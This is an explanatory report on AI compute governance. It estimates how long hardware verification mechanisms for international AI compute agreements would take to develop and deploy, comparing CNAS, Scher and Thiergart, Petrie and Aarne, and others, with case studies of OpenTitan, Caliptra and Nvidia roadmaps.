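# How long it would take to deploy hardware that verifies AI compute agreements

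## What a compute agreement must verify, and with what hardware

A compute agreement is an agreement between states that limits, or sets conditions on, the use of large numbers of AI chips. AI chips are specialized processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips, that developers use by the thousands in data centers to train and run large AI models. "Compute" means the processing power they supply. No compute agreement is in force. The people who propose one generally think that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm across borders, and they doubt that a government would restrain its own developers unless it could check that its rivals were doing the same.

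Chips are a convenient subject for an agreement because they can't be copied over a network, as data and algorithms can, and few firms can make them. TSMC alone manufactures about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. Chips could also do part of the checking. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in an AI chip, or in a device attached to it, that helps verify or enforce a rule about the chip's use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated the readiness of 20 ways of governing AI hardware and found that the ones treaties need most are the least mature. Lead time is therefore important. It runs from the start of serious work on a mechanism until the mechanism covers enough chips for an agreement to rely on it.

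### Two states and a cap on training runs

Suppose two rival states, A and B, agree to cap the size of training runs, the long computations that produce a new AI model. Size usually means the number of arithmetic operations a run takes. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for agreements or their verification. The four that specify a prohibited level put it between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. In this example, A and B set the cap at 10²⁵.

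The size of a run is the number of chips, times the operations each performs per second, times the seconds they work. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, 10,000 chips reach the cap in about 29 days, and 1,000 chips reach it in about 290. Inspecting a single chip can't show a violation, because the cap applies to the total across all the chips in a run. So A and B each have to know where the other's chips are, what the declared ones are doing, and that there are no undeclared ones.

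Inspectors need to track where chips are after counting them, because a chip they saw in a declared data center in January may be somewhere else by March. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore propose establishing where the chips are once, either by declaration and inspection or at the factory, and then monitoring them continuously.

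A can know where a data center is without knowing whether it is answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. B would declare its workloads, and A would check that the declarations are true, that the declared work is permitted, and that it accounts for nearly all the hours the chips were running. The larger the cluster, the smaller the unexplained share of those hours must be. If A can account for 95 percent of the time of 100,000 chips, the missing 5 percent equals 5,000 chips working around the clock, enough to reach the cap in about 58 days.

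Undeclared chips are the hardest part. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. Koopmanschap and Barten, who cite these figures, estimate that on the order of a million chips are unaccounted for, since much of the remainder is probably traceable too. Satellites can identify a data center of about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, by its cooling equipment, but smaller sites look like ordinary commercial buildings. Even a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape notice if its owner is trying to hide it, and in the example above 10,000 chips need only a month.

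A cheater will exploit the weakest check. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore treat a verification scheme's chance of catching a violation as roughly that of its weakest part. Knowing exactly what B's declared chips were doing would help A little if B had a second cluster in a warehouse. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory instead of relying on a hunt for secret data centers. If every new chip is tracked, the search for hidden ones is a one-time task, limited to chips that existed when the agreement began. Each year of untracked production before then makes that task larger.

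### Attestation, location verification and usage logs

Three functions recur in nearly all the proposals.

Attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by a chip about its identity, its software or what it has run. The chip signs messages with a secret number, its private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that a message came from that chip and that nobody altered it. A can use attestation to check which chip is responding and whether it is running agreed software, which helps A verify both where declared chips are and what they are doing.

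Location verification checks roughly where a declared chip is, usually by timing its replies to signals from servers at known places. The chip signs each reply, and since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply limits how far the chip can be from the server. The Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require location verification on exported AI chips, passed a House committee unanimously in March 2026, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026).

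A usage log is a protected record of the work a chip has done, which a verifier can compare with what the owner declared. Meters on the chip count something that tracks computation, such as clock cycles, and the chip signs the totals. The log helps verify what declared chips are doing, and the verifier could also re-run a random sample of the declared work to see whether the results match.

All three depend on the private key staying secret. If B can read the key out of a chip and load it into another machine, that machine can answer A's signals from the declared site while the real chip works elsewhere. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes this attack for location checks.

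None of the three finds an undeclared chip, because a chip that nobody knows about receives no signals and sends no logs. The closest hardware solution is a lock that stops a chip from working unless it regularly receives a new digital license, which could soon make a hidden cluster useless. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) argues for building such a lock into the chip itself to defend against theft and diversion. But locks in new chips would not affect legacy chips, which were made without verification built in, and someone would still have to find those by older means.

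### In the chip, in its firmware, or beside it

The same function can sit in different places, and the choice does more than anything else to set the lead time.

Designers can build the verification hardware into the chip. This gives the closest view of the computation, since the chip handles the code and data directly. But the same chip must then run the computation and verify it, and manufacturers have usually preferred speed to security when the two conflicted. Mistakes are also expensive, because nobody can repair a flaw in finished circuits. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

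A verification mechanism can go into firmware, the low-level code that runs a device and that the maker can update after sale. An update can add it to chips already in data centers, which have much of what it needs. H100s contain counters for operations, memory traffic and power, and many chips have secure boot, which checks the signature on their firmware before they start. But the counters were built to help engineers find bugs, and Ansari judges them the weakest basis for metering against an opponent who wants to cheat, because they can be accessed through firmware interfaces.

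Verification hardware can also be a separate device attached to the chip or server, such as a tap on the network cables or a power meter. Such a device can be retrofitted, meaning added to hardware that is already made or installed. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that engineers could in principle assemble from off-the-shelf parts, provided that guards, access controls and inspections protect the wiring. Simple sensors measure the chip only from outside. A power meter can authenticate its own readings, but they don't show what the chip computed. More ambitious designs, such as the flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), put a monitoring processor in a secure enclosure with the AI chip. Like the other hardware in this section, attached devices do not detect undeclared compute. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually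 Trusted Processors* (2026), which describes a scheme for recording the traffic of declared clusters, explicitly leaves undeclared compute out of its scope.

### How hard the other side will try

How secure all this has to be depends on the opponent. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), distinguishes three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very keen to avoid detection. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend substantial sums but still want to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend very heavily and do not care whether they are detected.

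Verification hardware can have two grades of physical protection. Physical interference with a tamper-evident device leaves traces that an inspector can find. A tamper-proof device either resists interference or responds to it by erasing its secrets or disabling itself, with no inspector present. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) calls the self-erasing kind tamper-responsive and gives examples ranging from deleting stored data to permanent self-destruction. CNAS proposes starting with firmware updates, then using tamper-evident chips where inspectors can visit occasionally, and later tamper-proof chips that make visits less necessary.

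Each step up takes longer because it requires engineering that AI chips have never needed. Chip security was developed largely to protect users from outsiders, but here the user may be the attacker, with physical access to the hardware and help from a national laboratory. Secure enclosures exist for small devices that produce little heat, such as smart cards. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, and its enclosure must let out the heat and let through very fast data connections without giving an attacker a way in. The enclosure may also need power in transit to keep its sensors running. O'Gara and colleagues point out that it must almost never raise a false alarm, because in a cluster of thousands of chips even a rare fault would cause regular interruptions. Once the engineering is done, hired attackers need time to try to break in.

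As states, A and B have the money of an open adversary, and Scher and Thiergart plan for well-resourced governments trying to subvert the checks. But a party to an agreement normally wants to be seen keeping it. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies a rule from cryptography to this case: the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught must exceed the expected gain from cheating. Tamper-evident hardware may be enough to meet that condition. If B has tampered with 1 percent of its chips, inspectors who examine 300 at random and recognize any tampering they see have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one tampered chip.

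Ansari also favors the tamper-evident standard, with nuclear inspection as the model. But if B believes that one forbidden training run would bring a decisive military advantage, the penalty has to be enormous to outweigh that gain. And if B has decided to leave the agreement, it will no longer care about being caught. A would learn of the tampering from the broken seals, but the chips would go on running. For an agreement that both sides want to keep, tamper-evident hardware looks like the sensible first target, partly because it should arrive sooner.

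### The stages of lead time

Lead time has five stages. Research establishes whether a function can work and survive attack. Design turns it into a chip layout, a firmware release or a device that a factory can produce. Fabrication then produces the chips or devices. Next, the mechanism has to spread through the installed base, which is all the AI chips in use at a given time. Finally, the other side has to accept it.

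A function built into new chips goes through every stage, and it spreads only as fast as owners buy the new model. Firmware skips fabrication. An attached device needs a factory, though a less demanding one, and technicians must then install it at each site. In the UN board's brief, expert estimates for hardware that could serve rival states range from two years to never. Much of that variation arises because the experts have different mechanisms and opponents in mind.

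Even if a mechanism covered 99 percent of chips, A could not rely on it unless the remaining chips were switched off, under guard, or scattered too thinly to work together. One percent of 20.2 million chips is about 200,000, which is twenty times the number needed in the example to break the cap in a month.

Getting rivals to accept the hardware could be the slowest stage, and it is easy to leave out of a schedule. B will suspect that a device from A contains a hidden channel for espionage or a means of sabotage, while A will suspect that B has swapped the device for a doctored copy. Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same simple, open designs, watch over manufacture and assembly, scan the finished devices and take a random sample of them apart. Joint development from the start should save time, even though it slows the early stages, because if B's engineers first see a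 design after the factory has made a million units, any objection sends the work back to the design stage.

All of this would matter less if AI were changing slowly. Takeoff duration is the modeled time between one milestone in automating AI research and a higher one, such as superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work). Models of takeoff use different milestones, so a duration is meaningful only if both of its milestones are specified. Lead time is counted from when serious work on the hardware begins. If A and B wait for the first milestone before they begin, the whole lead time has to fit inside the takeoff; if they begin earlier, they can subtract the head start from the time that has to fit.

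## Published estimates of how long deployment would take

Published estimates of how long deployment would take range from about one year to about eight. The shortest is for attaching a device to chips already in data centers, with governments treating the work as an emergency. The longest is for building security features into new chips, which then replace old ones at the normal pace. For new chips, the estimates of development time are fairly similar, at roughly one to four years. They differ mostly in how long the new chips then take to spread and how widespread they must be before deployment counts as complete.

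### Estimates for new chips

In January 2024, CNAS estimated that leading chip firms would need at least 18 months and up to 4 years of technical work to put a hardened security module on every high-performance data center chip. The module would check that the chip's firmware was valid and current, and would stop the chip from running without an up-to-date operating license. CNAS thought most of the pieces already existed. Phones use similar features to block unauthorized apps, and online games use them to prevent cheating. The hard part is making them withstand an attacker with physical access to the chip. The estimate covers both tamper-evident and tamper-proof protection, so the range may partly reflect which attackers the module must withstand, not just uncertainty about the engineering.

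That estimate covers only development. Ansari's April 2026 literature review attributes to the CNAS report an estimate of 4 more years for "sufficiently widespread deployment", which brings the total to between 5.5 and 8 years. Ansari's paper is more than two years newer than the CNAS report, but it repeats the older deployment estimate without making a new one. CNAS also had a different first use in mind, enforcing export controls. Modules on exported chips are useful for that from the first shipment, but States A and B get little from them until they cover most of each other's chips.

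Petrie and Aarne (2025) estimate in *Part II* of a study of flexHEGs for the British research agency ARIA that deployment would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day the manufacturer starts active work. They guess that getting the hardware into all the leading chip designs would take 1 to 4 years. Nvidia does not publish its design schedules, but according to sources Petrie and Aarne mention, a major architectural change takes about 3 years from design to rollout. They then add 2.7 to 3.9 years for the older generation to stop being useful in frontier development, a figure they take from Epoch AI's data on Nvidia chips.

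This sum reaches its low end only if both parts take their shortest time, and its high end only if both take their longest, so values near the middle are more likely. If the two parts vary independently and every value within each range is equally likely, there is an 80% chance that the total falls between roughly 4.5 and 7 years.

Scher and Thiergart (November 2024) are more optimistic. They estimate 2 to 5 years for new chips with stronger security, including the time for those chips to spread throughout the world's stock of computing power. The chips would have to withstand a leading state that has physical access to them and might spend billions of dollars on getting around the checks. Scher and Thiergart would like the mechanisms to make a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. But they assume worldwide political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks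 of September 11, 2001.

The low end of their range is hard to reconcile with their estimates for the individual stages. Elsewhere in the same work, they allow at least two years to develop a more secure chip, including testing and time for the parties to confirm that nobody has planted a backdoor, and more than another year for the new chips to become a large fraction of all computing power. Together these come to over three years, so a two-year lead time would require unusually fast design or considerable overlap between the stages. Three to five years fits their reasoning better.

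### Estimates for retrofits

Scher and Thiergart estimate that adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips or servers would take 1 to 3 years. In their discussion of location verification, they estimate 1 to 2 years to develop such a device and another year to mass-produce and install it. This should be quicker than producing a new AI chip because the added processor can be much slower and simpler, so it is easier to secure and can be manufactured in large numbers without waiting for the next generation of AI chips.

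These figures are less precise than they appear. In an appendix that rates dozens of mechanisms, Scher and Thiergart estimate 2 to 5 years for the main flexHEG design, in an entry that also covers retrofits. Their estimates for much the same device therefore range from one to five years.

Petrie and Aarne give 2 to 4 years for deployment by firmware update or retrofit. They assume an outside development program costing $10 million to $100 million, with a tamper-evident enclosure that they think could be ready in 1 to 3 years. The 2-to-4-year estimate holds only if the hardware is easy to integrate with modern chips and workloads. If it isn't, deployment has to wait until the chip designers build the functions in themselves, and the range of 3.7 to 7.9 years applies instead. Petrie and Aarne call ease of integration the primary uncertainty, so engineers from A and B would have to try a retrofit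 to learn which estimate applies.

One of Petrie and Aarne's design goals was readiness for large-scale deployment by 2027, because AI developers may keep using data centers built from 2025 to 2030 for a long time. Their estimate of 2 to 4 years, counted from publication in April 2025, ends between spring 2027 and spring 2029. Meeting the goal therefore required starting almost immediately and finishing in about 2 years, the low end of their estimate.

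*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) gives the least specific estimate. It concludes that states could verify rules on AI development and deployment in data centers "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. One scheme it describes would require narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centers and a separate data center that both sides had verified, where computations could check sensitive work without revealing it.

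They also rate several kinds of agreement twice, once for today and once for a world after five years of serious effort. The rating for regulating data center computations changes from "no" to "yes", while the rating for detecting and responding to emergencies in computing systems changes only from "no" to "maybe". The "yes" rating would be the same if the work took three years, so five years is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

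Harack and colleagues deliberately assume a hard technical problem. In their scenario, developers can spread training over many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors can't concentrate on the large ones. Militaries and intelligence agencies also use AI for secret work that an agreement may still have to cover. The estimate of "a few years" is optimistic about effort, however, because it starts only after states have decided to invest.

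### The estimates by stage

The table separates development from production and spread where the sources allow it.

| Estimate | Hardware and opponent | Start and finish | Development | Production and spread | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 | Processor and tamper-proof enclosure added to existing chips; leading states | Emergency-level political will, to fitted chips | 1–2 years | About 1 year | 1–3 years |
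| Petrie and Aarne, April 2025 | Firmware or retrofit with a tamper-evident enclosure; opponents who want to avoid detection | Start of a development program, to deployment | Not separate | Not separate | 2–4 years, if integration is easy |
| Harack and colleagues, July 2025 | Narrow-purpose devices in data centers, plus a mutually verified data center; states with secrets to protect | Serious effort, to verification at scale | Not separate | Not separate | "A few years"; "yes" after five |
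| Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 | New chips with stronger security; leading states | Emergency-level political will, to a saturated stock | At least 2 years | Over 1 year | 2–5 years |
| Petrie and Aarne, April 2025 | FlexHEG functions built into new chips; the grade of protection can vary | Manufacturer starts work, to older chips dropping out of frontier development | 1–4 years | 2.7–3.9 years | 3.7–7.9 years |
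| CNAS, January 2024, with the spread that Ansari cites | Security module on new chips; from minimally to openly adversarial | Leading firms start work, to "sufficiently widespread deployment" | 1.5–4 years | 4 years | 5.5–8 years |

If A and B started the necessary work in January 2027, Scher and Thiergart's estimates imply that a retrofit would be in place between the start of 2028 and the start of 2030. Petrie and Aarne's estimates imply that an easy retrofit would arrive between 2029 and 2031, and that built-in hardware would replace the older chips between late 2030 and late 2034. The CNAS estimates, with Ansari's addition, range from mid-2032 to the start of 2035.

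### Different finish lines and real disagreements

For new chips, the midpoints of the three totals are 3.5 years (Scher and Thiergart), 5.8 years (Petrie and Aarne) and 6.75 years (CNAS with Ansari's addition). If Scher and Thiergart's "over a year" of spread means about one year, then three years of the 3.25-year gap between the lowest and highest totals come from the time the new chips need to spread. Their total would leave 2.5 years for development, which matches the midpoint in Petrie and Aarne and is close to the 2.75 years in CNAS.

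Even that difference may be mostly due to definitions. Scher and Thiergart measure the time until new chips make up a large fraction of the world's computing power, while Petrie and Aarne measure the time until older chips stop being useful at the frontier, which takes longer. If total computing power doubles every year, every new chip has the mechanism, and owners keep all their old chips, new chips supply half of the total after one year and about 94 percent after four. The same rate of replacement can therefore produce both the shortest and the longest figure for spread in the table.

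Neither end point is quite what A and B need. At the same rate, legacy chips would still supply 1 percent of the total after six and a half years, which in a large fleet is enough to break the cap. Estimates that end at "widespread" deployment don't include the time needed to shut down or guard those chips.

The sources disagree about the engineering of retrofits. Scher and Thiergart allow 1 to 3 years for a tamper-proof enclosure that has to withstand leading states. Petrie and Aarne also allow 1 to 3 years, but only for a tamper-evident enclosure, which they call a best-effort solution. They treat an enclosure that could stop an openly hostile state as a possible separate project, to pursue if promising approaches emerge, and give no date for it.

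The estimates differ partly because they assume efforts of different sizes. Scher and Thiergart accept that implementing many of their mechanisms would take thousands of people, and they assume that governments could easily supply them. Petrie and Aarne plan for a much smaller program but require more of the device, which would have to check complicated rules automatically without revealing the owner's work. These differences have opposite effects on the estimates, and they don't explain why the stronger enclosure should take no longer than the weaker one.

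Petrie and Aarne are more convincing on this point. They found only four products with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for the security of cryptographic devices. Nobody has publicly broken those four, but attackers broke an older IBM device, and it is unclear whether any of these devices would withstand an attack by a state. Designers would also have to adapt the protection to the heat AI chips produce. Money would speed up that work, but it doesn't guarantee that within three years they would have a design that could survive a state's attack.

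Scher and Thiergart's appendix gives another reason to doubt the short figure. They estimate 1 to 5 years for both tamper-evident and tamper-proof chips, but rate their feasibility differently. Tamper-evident chips rate "high", meaning that Scher and Thiergart know of no major technological hurdle. Tamper-proof chips rate "medium", meaning that some innovation is still necessary, though fewer than 200 experts could probably complete it in a year. A delay in that innovation would lengthen the estimate for tamper-proof chips but not the one for tamper-evident chips.

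A second disagreement is over whether chips already in use are secure enough. CNAS thought firmware updates could deliver early versions of an operating license in the short term. Scher and Thiergart suspect current chips are too insecure to rely on against a leading state, since it is unclear how well an H100 protects its private key. They allow 2 to 4 years for location verification, even though timing the replies is straightforward. Much of that time might be unnecessary if independent attackers tried hard to extract the keys and failed. If the attackers succeeded, A and B would need better-protected hardware, and Scher and Thiergart think new chips would add at least two years.

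Lead time depends as much on the opponent's willingness to admit inspectors as on the opponent's skill. Scher and Thiergart estimate less than two years for a method that identifies workloads from outside measurements such as power draw, provided that inspectors can first read some of the code and record what permitted work looks like. They estimate 2 to 5 years for a flexHEG that classifies workloads without showing anyone the code. The design in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also accepts more access in exchange for a shorter lead time, relying on guards and inspectors instead of new chips. Refusing such access lengthens the lead time, even if all the engineers agree about the hardware.

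### How far to trust the estimates

The estimates come from a small circle, and two of the three development figures share an author. Their close agreement on development time for new chips is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if separate groups had reached it independently. Onni Aarne wrote the CNAS report with Tim Fist and Caleb Withers (CNAS, 2024), then co-wrote the flexHEG study with James Petrie. Aarne and Aaron Scher are also two of the many authors on *Verification for International AI Governance*. Ben Harack and colleagues note in that report that being an author doesn't imply agreement with every claim, so Aarne and Scher may not endorse its schedule in detail. Scher and Thiergart cite the CNAS report for many of the mechanisms they rate, and they thank Petrie, Withers and Harack for discussion or feedback.

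None of these publications comes from a chip manufacturer, although manufacturers would have to do much of the work and know best how long their design cycles are. Most of the figures are judgments about projects that nobody has done. The clearest exception is how long older chips take to drop out of frontier use, which Petrie and Aarne estimate from data on actual fleets. A May 2025 survey of hardware-enabled mechanisms by O'Gara and colleagues still listed lead time among the topics needing more investigation.

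Scher and Thiergart describe most of their numbers as quick, preliminary estimates in which they have low confidence, and they call their assumptions about staffing and political will very optimistic. Petrie and Aarne label their figure for chip design a rough estimate. Neither pair attaches a probability to its ranges, so a reader can't tell whether "1 to 3 years" has a 50% or a 90% chance of containing the true value. The difference matters a great deal to a government deciding when to begin.

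The estimates also have no track record. They count from when firms or governments begin serious work, so a year in which little happens neither confirms nor refutes them. Scher and Thiergart did give one estimate tied to the calendar. In November 2024 they thought secure on-chip location mechanisms were at least two years away. In April 2026 Ansari still listed on-chip metering, a related function, among the mechanisms that require research and development. That is consistent with their caution, but it doesn't test the upper end of any range.

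The ranges are probably too short. They estimate how fast the work could go with committed firms, strong political support or easy integration, and none includes the time needed to reach those conditions. They also assume that the project succeeds. Expert views in the UN board's brief extend to "never", which a range of years can't include, so a government that plans around the midpoint of a range is assuming that the hardware will work.

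Progress in AI could, however, shorten development, which Petrie and Aarne measure in person-years, by automating much of the design and testing. It would save less time in manufacturing and installation. It would also help attackers. Scher and Thiergart doubt that mechanisms designed for today's threats would withstand superintelligent AI, so faster progress might also make a design obsolete sooner.

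Despite these weaknesses, the estimates support an order of events. In every source that estimates both, a device attached to existing chips comes before new chips have spread, and no source estimates that hardware able to resist a leading state would take less than a year. The estimates are much less useful for choosing a date. Trying to build the hardware would narrow the range more than another survey of opinion, and a first attempt need not be large. Petrie and Aarne think adapting existing tamper-evident methods to data center chips would take 2 to 10 person-years, which a team of five could complete in two years or less.

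## Building verification into new chips: design, fabrication and past cases

Published estimates of the time needed to get a new security function into leading AI chips range from one to four years. We can partly check these estimates against real projects, because chip companies have recently built security functions similar to those A and B would need and have announced when some stages ended.

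### From specification to volume shipment

Suppose A and B want every new AI chip to contain a small circuit that keeps a signed usage log. Engineers begin with a specification, which states what the circuit must do, which attacks it must withstand and how it connects to the rest of the chip. The chip's architects then settle on the main components, a stage called the architecture freeze. A function proposed after the freeze usually has to wait for a later chip, because adding it would require changes to parts that other teams are already designing.

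Logic designers describe the circuit in code, and other engineers check the code by simulating it and running thousands of tests. They may also use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a design has a stated property, such as never releasing its private key. The team then freezes the logic and turns the code into a physical layout. Tape-out is when the team sends the finished layout to the factory.

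The factory builds the circuits on silicon wafers, one layer at a time. Packaging follows, and for an AI chip this includes joining the chip to stacks of memory. Engineers then test the first samples, and if they find a serious fault in the circuits, they have to change the layout and go back to tape-out. Otherwise ramp-up begins, and output rises from samples to large volumes.

Google launched OpenTitan in 2018 with the non-profit lowRISC and other partners. The project produced an open-source root of trust, a small secure chip that holds a machine's keys and checks its firmware at startup. OpenTitan has published an unusually complete timeline, from the public announcement in November 2019 to the first Chromebooks with the chip in March 2026.

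The schedules of two AI products suggest how long the late stages take. In March 2025, the market research firm TrendForce (2025) expected production of Nvidia's GB300 chip to start by May and shipments of complete racks to grow in the third quarter. OpenAI had begun testing its first chip by June 2026 and planned to use it to answer customers' queries later that year, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026).

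| Stage | Example | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Specification, architecture and logic design | OpenTitan, announcement to logic freeze | 43 months |
| Final checks and layout | OpenTitan, logic freeze to tape-out | 5 months |
| Wafer processing, packaging and first tests | OpenTitan, tape-out to validated chips | 3 months |
| Further testing, fixes and preparation for production | OpenTitan, validated chips to start of production | 12 months |
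| Testing of a new AI chip | OpenAI's Jalapeño, announced tests to planned use | About 6 months or less |
| Ramp-up in a laptop | OpenTitan, start of production to first Chromebooks | 13 months |
| Ramp-up in an AI system | Nvidia's GB300, chip production to growing rack shipments (forecast) | 2–4 months |

The OpenTitan rows add up to six years and four months. An AI chip would divide that time differently between the stages. OpenTitan's design took a long time partly because the partners started from scratch on a kind of chip that nobody had brought to market. It spent only three months in the factory because it is a small chip. Baker and colleagues cite a figure of up to 100 layers for modern chips, and the factory has to finish each layer before starting the next. Even at one layer a day, 100 layers would take more than three months before packaging could start. Production of the GB300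 could ramp up quickly because it was an update of a chip already being made.

Redesign is the hardest stage to schedule. Based on OpenTitan's dates, each extra pass through the factory would take at least three months, plus the time to find the fault and correct the layout. Security hardware is especially likely to need a redesign, since some weaknesses appear only when skilled attackers test real chips. The German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC attacked OpenTitan's engineering and production chips in its laboratory. Its *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* reports that the work led to several hardening measures for future tape-outs. Measures that change the circuits can't be applied to existing chips. A realistic schedule for A and B should therefore leave time for outside attackers to test real chips before volume production, and probably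 for a second tape-out.

### Why a new chip every year doesn't mean a one-year lead time

Nvidia releases new AI hardware about once a year, but it develops several generations at once, so a function requested this year would not necessarily ship in next year's chips. A company whose chips take three years to develop can release one every year if it also starts one every year. The release schedule determines how often designers can add a function, but has little effect on how long that function then takes to reach customers.

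Nvidia's March 2026 plan was to ship Rubin in volume in the second half of 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028, according to The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia*. Nvidia had first shown Rubin in June 2024 and added Feynman to the roadmap in 2025, at least two years before each was due to ship, and design work had presumably begun by then. These dates fit the three years that *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives for a major architectural change.

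At that pace, a major change requested in December 2026 would reach customers around the end of 2029, after Feynman. A small block that engineers had already designed and checked might get in sooner. OpenTitan took 20 months from logic freeze to the start of production. On the same schedule, if Feynman entered production in late 2028, its logic would freeze in spring 2027. That would leave a few months, enough to insert a finished block but not to develop one. The real freeze may well come earlier, because Feynman will use stacked chips and custom memory and is far more complicated than OpenTitan. A later refresh of Feynman, which the Next Platform thinks likely, looks like a more realistic target for a request made now. Otherwise, the function would have to go into a generation that is not yet on the public roadmap.

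Roadmaps also slip. In June 2026, *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* (Shilov, 2026) relayed a report that Nvidia had dropped its four-chip version of Rubin Ultra over manufacturing concerns. *Probleme beim Packaging* (Schilling) attributed the cancellation to packaging problems. A report followed a week later that Kyber, the new rack for Rubin Ultra, would be delayed to 2028. SemiAnalysis blamed the circuit board that connects the rack's parts, according to *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026). Nvidia answered that its roadmap was intact, but *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) noted that its chief executive did not address the Kyber delay.

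If the reports are right, the problems were in packaging and assembly, not in the logic. A security block could be finished on time and still arrive a year late because another part of its package or rack isn't ready.

### Chip area is not the obstacle

Security circuits take up very little space on a chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks through an AI chip. Each block controls a simple operation that the chip can't do without, such as sending data left or right at a junction.

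When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to the party that authorizes the chip's use. The authorizer signs a license for that number and returns it. If the signature is valid, the block raises its allowance, which then falls by one with each operation. At zero, the block stops its part of the chip. A license can't be reused because the block generates a new random number each time, and an attacker can't steal a signing key from the chip because the block holds only the public key. To use the chip without a license, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks and leave the ordinary circuits next to them undamaged.

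The circuit that checks signatures is the largest part of a block, with about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The random number generator needs fewer than 100 gates, so the whole block fits within roughly 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100.

Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that chipmakers can build into their own data center chips, gives a second check. Its complete subsystem has 1,640,145 gates, according to *Caliptra 2.1*, a Microsoft blog post by Bryankel (2025). With the same conversion, that is about 6.6 million transistors, less than 0.01 percent of an H100. Memory would add to the total, but the share would still be negligible.

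Placing and checking the blocks takes more effort than finding room for them. Engineers must place them where they won't delay time-critical signals and confirm that every useful path through the chip passes through several of them. Otherwise a programmer could write software that uses only the unguarded paths.

The off-switch also requires a political agreement before tape-out. Its main design wires the authorizer's public key permanently into the circuit, so A and B would have to decide by then who holds the matching private key, or how to divide control of it between them. If they changed their minds later, they would need new chips.

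### OpenTitan, Caliptra and confidential computing

OpenTitan shows how long a working security chip can take to reach a data center. When production began in February 2025, Google said that Chromebooks with the chip would arrive later that year and that data centers would get it shortly afterwards (*Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon*, 2025). The Chromebooks arrived in March 2026. Google then expected the chip to reach data centers later that year, eight years after the project began (*OpenTitan shipping in production*, 2026).

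OpenTitan's partners started from nothing, and a government in a hurry could develop the next such chip faster. Google had been shipping devices with roots of trust since 2009, so it could wait for a more transparent one. The partners were also working out how companies and universities could develop a commercial chip in the open, and a second project could reuse much of their work. By 2026 they were running more than 40,000 tests on the design every night, and the Caliptra project was already adapting some of its parts.

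It is also a separate chip, which limits its use against a hostile owner. Google (2024) explains in its security documentation that an attacker can bypass an external root of trust by tampering with the slow connection between it and the processor. Putting the root of trust inside the processor makes this attack much harder.

Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia established Caliptra, a shared security block, in 2022. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) dates version 1.0 to February 2024 and version 2.0 to April 2025, and Microsoft introduced version 2.1 that October. The four companies, some of them direct competitors, therefore took about two years to agree on the block and finish it, then 14 months for a major revision and six more for a smaller one. If A and B could add a usage log to Caliptra instead of designing a new block, the work might take six to 14 months.

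But a Caliptra release is a design that a chipmaker still has to build into a chip. In its specification, CHIPS Alliance calls Caliptra a "committed intercept" for Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and for AMD's server chips, meaning that the companies have committed to including it. Google listed Caliptra among its data center security hardware in 2024 but didn't name a chip that contained it. The security chip company Axiado offers Caliptra 1.0 as an option in one product family. None of this establishes when a leading AI chip with Caliptra was first used in a data center, so the case can help estimate how long it takes to design a block, but not the whole lead time.

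Caliptra also does only part of what A and B need. A chip uses it mainly at startup and during firmware updates, to establish its identity and show which firmware it is running. Recording what the chip computes over the following months would require additional circuits that can access the workload.

Confidential computing, which encrypts data in use and supports attestation, is more closely tied to the workload. Nvidia introduced it on the H100, announced in 2022. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) reported that confidential computing on GPUs still did not cover workloads that use several GPUs together, but that Nvidia had suggested its next generation would support them. Training runs near the cap in the example use thousands of GPUs, so A and B would have to wait until the function works across a cluster, which can be years after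 it first goes on sale.

This precedent shows that Nvidia can build serious security into its flagship chips when customers want it. Customers wanted confidential computing because it protects their models and data. A usage log would let a foreign government check on the customer, so Nvidia would have much less commercial reason to add one quickly.

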